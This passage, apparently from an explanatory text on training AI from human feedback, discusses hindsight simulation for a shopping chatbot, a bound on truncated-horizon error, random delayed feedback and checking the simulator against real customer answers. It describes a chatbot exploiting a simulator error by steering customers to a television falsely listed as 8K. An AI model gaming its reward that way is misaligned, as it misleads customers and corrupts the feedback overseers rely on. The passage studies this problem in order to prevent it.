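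This removes the reward for misleading the evaluator about a given purchase, but the chatbot can still influence which product the customer buys. Suppose the simulator wrongly reports that one television has 8K resolution. A chatbot that steers customers to that television gets good ratings after every simulated purchase, so training reinforces the advice. Optimisation can exploit errors in a simulator just as it exploits errors in a reward model.

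The simulated outcomes must also extend far enough into the future. Liang and colleagues proved that, for rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, stopping after N steps causes an error of at most γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this limit is 9 without hindsight (N = 0), 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that the evaluator sees correct outcomes. In the shopping test, the outcome was whether a product had a listed feature, which is much easier to simulate than the results of medical or financial advice over several years.

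Developers could combine hindsight simulation, which changes what evaluators know when they rate a case, with Christiano's coin, which determines which cases they rate. Feedback in Christiano's scheme may arrive long after the decision, so a shop could ask a random sample of customers about their televisions after six months of use. This would not require a simulator, but the chatbot would give advice for six months before receiving its first correction.

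The shop could also train the chatbot on simulated outcomes and use the real answers to check the simulator. If the simulator correctly predicted the experiences of all 300 customers in a random sample, the shop could be 95% confident that the simulator's error rate was below 1% for the products customers were buying at the time. Once further training changed what the chatbot recommended, the shop would need a new sample.
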